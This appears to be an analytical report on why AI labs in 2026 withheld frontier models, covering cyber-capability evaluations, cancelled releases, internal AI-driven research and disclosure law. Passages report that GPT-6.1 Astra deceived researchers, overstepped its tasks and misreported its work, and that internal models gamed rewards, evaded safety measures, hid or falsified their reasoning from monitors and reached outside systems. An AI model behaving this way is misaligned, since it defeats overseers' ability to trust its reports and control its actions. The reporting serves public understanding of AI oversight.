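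Xerox is the closer parallel for the researchers who left. Robert Metcalfe and the founders of Adobe left because Xerox would not sell their work the way they wanted, and De Freitas and Shazeer left Google for a similar reason. But Xerox let Metcalfe have Ethernet for almost nothing, whereas Google's chief executive personally tried to keep De Freitas and Shazeer, and the company later paid a large sum to get them back.

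Kodak is the closer financial parallel, but only for what happened after the new product went on sale. Kodak could not earn as much from digital pictures as from film, and Google earns less from a conversation than from a page of links. Search revenue grew by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, according to Hill (2026), in *Google’s $500B Market Value Loss Raises Questions About AI’s Profit Potential*. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the growth of AI Mode contributed to the slowdown because it brought in less advertising money. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on 29 October, cutting its market value by about $500 billion, five times the loss after Bard's mistake.

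Investors may have overreacted to AI's role in the slowdown in search growth. If search had grown by 17 percent again, its revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher in the quarter. Schindler said exchange rates were the largest cause of the slowdown, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* (2026), so AI Mode probably accounts for less than half of that shortfall. Investors also worried about heavy spending on data centers because it left Alphabet with negative free cash flow of about $9 billion.

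Kodak wanted to delay the switch to digital in its most profitable markets, whereas Google is now deliberately cannibalizing its own product. According to The News International's *Google loses $500B as AI search cannibalizes ad sales*, Kim Scott, who used to run part of Google's advertising business, told the BBC that the company would "rather eat its own lunch than allow someone else" to do it. Google is also much better equipped than Kodak was. Anybody could buy the parts for a digital camera, but few companies have the chips, data centers and researchers to build a leading AI model.

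"Kodak moment" is therefore a poor description of what Google did between 2020 and 2022, though it could still turn out to describe Google's search business. Kodak's film sales held up for decades after it took its first digital picture, so the continued growth of Google's search revenue four years after ChatGPT's release is reassuring but not conclusive. OpenAI says ChatGPT already handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. The search-marketing firm seoClarity, which counts searches more narrowly, put the figure at 7.5 percent in October 2026. Advertising buyers told the trade publication Digiday that clients were reconsidering 10 to 30 percent of their spending on Google search.

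## Which AI models have developers held back, and what followed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all held back AI models that they considered risky to release. The public usually got the model, or a close successor, within a year. Where outsiders can date a comparable rival model, it took six to nine months to appear in the early cases and at most a few weeks in 2026. Google's LaMDA was an exception, with no comparable rival for 18 months. Some employees now doubt that their companies can ever safely release their strongest models.

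### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any passage a user gave it. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would publish only a small version at first, because people could use the full one to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns, and the small one had about a twelfth as many.

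OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 while it watched for misuse. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of evidence doesn't show whether the caution worked, because there would also have been little misuse if OpenAI had overestimated the danger.

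Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, six to nine months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, saying the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had weakened Anthropic's reason for waiting, much as it ended Google's reluctance to release LaMDA.

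Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude probably helped ChatGPT build a lead in users that Claude has never closed, but the company survived and went public in November 2026.

### How long did Claude Mythos Preview's lead last?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. It was a general-purpose model, like the company's earlier Opus 4.6, but much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

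Anthropic gave nearly 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model, and it announced no plans to sell this one.

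The best measure of Mythos Preview's lead is "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost matched this within weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that the model had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks. In results AISI published in May, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's original score. The Decoder shows both models averaging about 22 steps.

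Anthropic's lead on this test lasted 23 days by public dates, or at least nine weeks if we include the six weeks or more that Anthropic had the model before announcing it. OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 for some time before AISI published its result, which would shorten the lead.

Anthropic's model also kept improving. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave this version to its partners too.

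Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between the models well. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was ahead, and so is CAISI's test of attacks on a web browser, in which it scored well above GPT-5.5. Anthropic therefore probably kept some lead on the hardest hacking tasks after OpenAI had caught up on the original network test.

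The tests are also a limited measure of danger, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These limits matter less for comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, because both models faced the same test.

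The two companies made an unusual jump at almost the same time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company with a 23-day lead would have models that could handle tasks only about 12 percent longer than its rival's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went far beyond the trend. OpenAI could hardly have copied a model that almost nobody could use, so it probably reached the same ability mainly through its own work.

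Anthropic's partners therefore had less of a head start than Anthropic had intended. It invited about 150 more organizations in early June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, so about three-quarters of all the invited organizations joined only after a rival had matched the model's first network result. But the early partners had several weeks to fix flaws, and ordinary customers may not have been able to get GPT-5.5 to do what it did in AISI's tests, because a model on sale may refuse to help with an attack.

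### One model, two sets of safeguards

By June Anthropic had started selling models from the same family as Mythos Preview. It published a safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the preview.

Hürriyet Daily News reports that the US government then briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models in June. The government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Unlike the other cases here, in which developers chose to hold a model back, this one involved a government removing products that were already available.

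By September, Anthropic could sell a powerful model while restricting its most dangerous uses. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a secondary source, says Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been available to everyone since 1 September. It either refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these safeguards for defenders and researchers whom Anthropic has vetted. The older Mythos Preview remains available only to Glasswing partners.

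This arrangement lets Anthropic sell the public access to the model while withholding some of its abilities. It works only if the safeguards work, because a customer who gets around them has, in effect, the restricted model.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It expected the update to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help, but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks it was given.

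OpenAI's public explanation was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The two explanations probably describe the same behavior. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both unsafe and a poor product for a company that wants software to do its bookkeeping, so safety and unreadiness are hard to separate as reasons for holding it back.

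OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. It described the model as its most capable for complex professional work, such as building financial models, and said Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems for a while, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

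OpenAI sold a successor after working on stronger safeguards. This supports its explanation, although outsiders cannot easily tell how much the behavior improved. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry, since it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Dropping a finished model went against its commercial interests, so its concern was probably sincere.

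OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as a product, but customers lost little because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and a newer version came out before the end of the year. The case is closer to a carmaker cancelling one year's model than to AT&T's order to stop work on magnetic recording.

### Thirteen days of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach." Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

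Access ran through a program called Fairwind. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vetted each organization, limited use to approved teams and barred partners from sharing or reselling access. It gave no date for a public release.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription of at least $20 a month. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

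Google was not the only company with such a model while it held Argon back, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks before Google announced Argon. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the two models had the same score on the general index of Artificial Analysis. They may still differ at hacking, the ability that worried Google.

Competition probably shortened the wait. Google launched Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1. Google's prices were due to double after 30 November, so it seems to have wanted to win customers quickly. But the 13-day wait was also long enough for selected testers to find serious problems, and Google had said from the start that a wider release would follow.

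Google also used Argon for its own work. It says the model increased the code changes submitted by its AI agents by more than 35 percent and reduced the number that engineers had to reverse by nearly a third.

Later in October, Google first released Argon's successor, Carbon, only to cybersecurity specialists. The company may be making a short restricted release its normal way to launch a strong model.

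The table compares the cases. Times in the last column run from the developer's announcement, or from training for the first Claude.

| Model | When held back | Stated reason | Who had access | Time until a rival had something comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Public got smaller versions, then the full one after 9 months | 6 months |
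| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Safety research, and not speeding up AI progress | Not on sale until March 2023 | 6 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Hacking | Nearly 50 partners, then about 150 more | About 3 weeks on the network test, longer on harder tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | High-risk hacking and life-science requests | Vetted organizations; the public can buy Fable 5.1 | Not known |
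| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | Not known, as outsiders could not test it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Hacking | Vetted partners for 13 days, then paying customers | None: GPT-6 Astra was already out |

Most of the dates don't count the time before each announcement, and "comparable" means something different in each row. For example, Gokaslan and Cohen copied GPT-2 as closely as they could, while GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on one test. No row shows a rival waiting for the leader's permission or needing the leader's model.

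### What unreleased models have done in mathematics

Companies can show what a model can do without letting anyone use it. Mathematics suits this well because outsiders can check a proof even if they know nothing about the system that produced it.

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI said in September had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

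On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, every input at which the zeta function equals zero is a complex number whose real part is one-half. These inputs determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

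Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved an analogous result in an easier setting. The argument depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge credits himself with replacing this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude with calculating how many the argument needed. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense.

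He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a written paper. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers from the Lean community checked both within a day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
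2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several separate programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that mathematicians using Lean normally accept. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, about 220 times shorter than the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

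The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long, still relies on 13 unproved hypotheses and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. The conditions for the prize include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

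A checked proof is much better evidence about an unreleased model than a benchmark score that only the developer can reproduce. But it does not show how often the model fails, or how much it needed an expert like Alpöge to choose the approach. Alpöge announced the proof in the week Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq, timing he called "horrible", and he rejected the cynical explanation. Whatever the reason, the company got worldwide publicity for a model that customers could not buy.

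The demonstrations also show rivals what is possible. OpenAI now knows that an AI model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it has 17 million lines of working code to study.

### Staff who doubt that release will ever be safe

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of her sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

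Her sources gave two main technical reasons. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The other, they said, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't do.

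If these accounts are accurate, a developer could not fix the problem just by adding filters before release, because its safety tests would be unreliable. This would be a stronger reason to withhold a model than the risk of hacking. Anthropic can offer a dangerous hacking tool only to trusted defenders, but restricting access does little good if the model deceives trusted users too.

The companies answered in general terms. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models as well as their release. The spokesperson also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that the unreleased models are far stronger or that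 employees are worried.

The article relies on more than two dozen sources, a lot for a report of this kind, but names none of the employees. Mills describes no internal test results that outsiders could examine. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, so the number of sources is weak evidence of how common their view is. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the accusation that they would put profit before safety.

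The sources' account has some support. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for behavior much like what they describe, and it had to explain that decision publicly. The warnings about a model's power seem unlikely to be a form of advertising, since they came with accusations against the companies' own executives.

According to Business Today, some insiders favor giving outsiders only limited access to the strongest models, through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then get help with a particular problem but could not use the model for anything they liked. But researchers warn that testing and using such models internally is risky. In 2026 both companies reported security incidents in which models under test had gained access to outside computer systems. A withheld AI model may still be in use inside the company, where it could cause harm, unlike the answering machine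 that AT&T kept in a laboratory.

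## What lets an AI lab keep its best model to itself, and what pushes it to sell?

An AI lab can keep its best model to itself because its researchers can still use it to build the next one. But labs need far more money for computing than they earn, and customers pay for new models. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to nearly $900 billion of computing, about 11 times its yearly revenue. A lab can relieve some of this pressure by selling a weaker model. An agreement among rivals to slow down could relieve more, but no binding agreement exists, and antitrust law might forbid one.

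### What an unsold model does for its owner

Xerox's staff used the unsold Alto, but it could do little to help them design its successor. An AI model can write code, run experiments and check results, and a lab can run thousands of copies at once.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index runs from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI does everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own, were working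 on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard way to measure this and that letting AI judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Anthropic has run into this limit because people can't keep up with the code they now have to review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

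The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates vary a great deal with the method. Those below come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

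| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Employees' own productivity, from informal polls in October | 12 times |
| Progress on tests, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Progress on tests, with those models | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Progress on tests, with other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

METR treats the employee polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

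METR also gives reasons to doubt its own figure. Its tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports doubts from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than its models' abilities. That could be true even if METR is right about training, since labs also need computing for experiments.

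A lab can profit from its own model even if these gains don't feed on themselves, since even the lowest estimates suggest a useful gain. Some doubt that they will. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

OpenAI has published a different measure, which tracks how well its models predict text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model scores better still. This suggests that OpenAI's progress has also sped up, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

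A lab can use an AI model internally and sell it at the same time. In the simple model of withholding, the value of internal use therefore adds to the lab's income whether or not it sells the AI model, and favors withholding only if selling would reduce that value.

### What AI researchers expected

Selling its best model could make a lab's own use of it less valuable in two main ways. Customers would use computing power that the lab's researchers could have used, and rivals could use the model to speed up their own research. Researchers mentioned both in interviews for Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

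Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected labs to keep research-capable models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on factors such as government action or company culture.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
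|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would benefit from it | 12 | The lab needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 | Governments might step in | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business or culture favors openness | 6 |
| | | Outside customers can find more valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

One researcher who had worked at a leading lab illustrated the argument about computing with a rough example. If $100,000 of computing can do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, a customer would have to pay a very high price to outbid the lab's own staff. This argument weakens as a lab gets more computing power, because the lab would do its most valuable research first and each further experiment would probably be worth less.

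A startup founder thought labs were less likely to keep their best models secret than people assume, because labs have to raise billions of dollars every year. "Holding a model back is expensive," he said. A researcher at a leading lab said that if a lab hoarded such a model, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." In June 2026, however, the government made Anthropic suspend access to some of its models.

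The study is small and may not be representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, one researcher developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, whose maker has a stake in the question, to sort the answers into positions. The abstract gives a higher figure of 17 out of 25, but this counts people who expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use, which is a looser claim than expecting labs not to release them at all.

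Events since then have mostly fitted the mixed views of those six people. Anthropic sells Fable 5, from the same family as Mythos 5, a model that employees said made them about six times as productive. But METR saw results for three newer models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and not released.

### The need for revenue

Anthropic's finances show how hard it would be for an independent lab to stop selling. On 19 November 2026 it became the first leading AI developer to sell shares to the public. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Google, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

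Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to partners including Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The $107.3 billion it just raised would cover about 12 percent of that. The contracts presumably run for several years, so Anthropic doesn't need the whole sum now. But it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect its annual cash flow to turn positive until 2030.

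A lab that withholds only its newest model still earns income from its older ones, so it risks only the income from customers who would switch to a competitor. That income can be large. OpenAI told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It said its annual revenue rate had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, so it had a reason to present its growth favorably.

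Investors are asking whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast while open-source competitors offer cheaper tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Amazon, which owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic, and Google, which owns about 13 percent, compete with it but also distribute its models, so they earn money when it sells more. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic assured investors that its chief executive's call to slow AI progress "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

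Google is freer to wait before selling its best model. Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was about seven and a half times Anthropic's $17 billion, and most of Alphabet's revenue did not depend on selling access to AI models. Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs inside large technology companies to have more freedom to keep a model internal.

Employees who want their work used can also push a lab to sell, as LaMDA's developers did at Google, but there is less evidence of this in 2026. The share sale made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires on paper, which gives them a stake in the company's revenue, but employees who have spoken out recently have mostly wanted their companies to be more careful. On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters to demand a ban on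 AI systems that improve themselves.

### Selling a weaker version

A lab can earn money from its best model without letting outsiders use it, by selling a smaller model distilled from it. Large developers routinely distill their biggest models, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The smaller models are cheaper to run, so serving customers takes less computing away from research.

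A lab that keeps its best model and sells a weaker one still has to compete with whatever else customers can buy. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading public ones and cheaper to use. If a lab's public model fell that far behind the leaders, customers would have little reason to pay extra for it. A leading rival selling a better model could take those customers much sooner.

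This compromise works least well for coding. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models to write software, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Writing software is also a large part of AI research, so the ability a lab has most reason to keep from its rivals is one its customers pay heavily for.

A lab could instead run the model itself and sell narrow products, such as security checks or help with drug research. Rivals would find it harder to train on the model's answers because they could not ask it whatever they liked. But the lab would have to understand each customer's business. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies know far less than outsiders about every subject except AI, and so have strong reasons to trade with those outsiders. Xerox took a similarly narrow approach with Ethernet and missed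 most of the technology's customers.

Selling a weaker version gets easier if the lab pulls ahead of its rivals. Suppose the lab's internal models improve by two points a month and its rivals' models by one. If they started level, the lab would be six points ahead after six months. It could then sell a model that matched its rivals' and keep the six-point lead to itself. This assumes rivals don't speed up too, which is doubtful because they also use their own models for research.

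### Agreeing to slow down

If every leading lab held back at the same time, none would lose customers to the others. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and it called for a way to slow or pause AI development across several countries, with checks on compliance. In the simple model, such an agreement reduces what a lab loses by waiting because rivals arrive later.

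Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they should rely on independent evaluators (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

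METR's assessment covered the weeks before and after Amodei's essay and found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the essay has not visibly slowed his company. This does not prove that he was insincere, since he was asking for a collective slowdown and Anthropic had said that slowing alone would achieve little.

Amodei's essay did not specify exactly what companies should limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an answer in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post published soon after Anthropic's listing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower value is better. To calculate its logarithm, developers average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then reverse the sign. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would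 have a log perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or a typical chance of about 47 percent. He expects more major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

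A limit of this kind has an advantage over a promise about releases because it would also cover models that a lab never sells. Pachocki himself notes that labs test on different texts, that the score does not correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. The score also does not reflect gains made after the first stage of training, such as those from teaching a model to reason step by step. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they were nearly three years apart, so a limit on perplexity alone would hardly have restrained OpenAI in that period.

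Microsoft has published a comparable figure of 0.819 for its own model, using OpenAI's test. This is a first step in measurement, but it does not commit Microsoft to a limit.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September goes no further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed it with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These terms concern how companies supervise themselves and can't be enforced in court. Altman has said talks about perplexity could advance the accord's goal of shared safety standards.

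All six signatories of the accord are American, and the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models may see little reason to join a similar one. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and that many people there doubt AI will soon improve itself explosively. If American labs alone stopped at a limit, Chinese developers could presumably reach it within a year or so.

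American companies also have to consider the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay better products could look like such an agreement. In 1969 the government accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a consent decree. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' refusal to compete on price.

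Sharing measurements and accepting outside auditors is probably less risky than agreeing on a common limit on capability, because each company still decides what to build and sell. Congress could remove that risk by setting the limit itself or by exempting the companies, and Amodei asked for government regulation.

### What the law makes labs reveal

A lab that keeps its best model internal also has to tell the public less about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the main laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026:

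| Rule | What developers must tell regulators about internal models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries every quarter of the risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Does not define "extensive" internal use; no register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; developers must register | Does not define "extensive" internal use; no protection for whistleblowers |
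| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety procedures; serious incidents | Detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Its ban on unapproved models applies only when they leave the company |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

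Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the company, but neither specifies whether "extensively" depends on the number of users, the length of time or the kind of work. A lab could have thousands of agents working on its next model and still describe this as testing.

An internal model can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report.

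Regulators mostly cannot check the information they receive. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results. Regulators also don't get the signals that a product on sale produces, such as customer complaints or tests by independent researchers. Nuclear power plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

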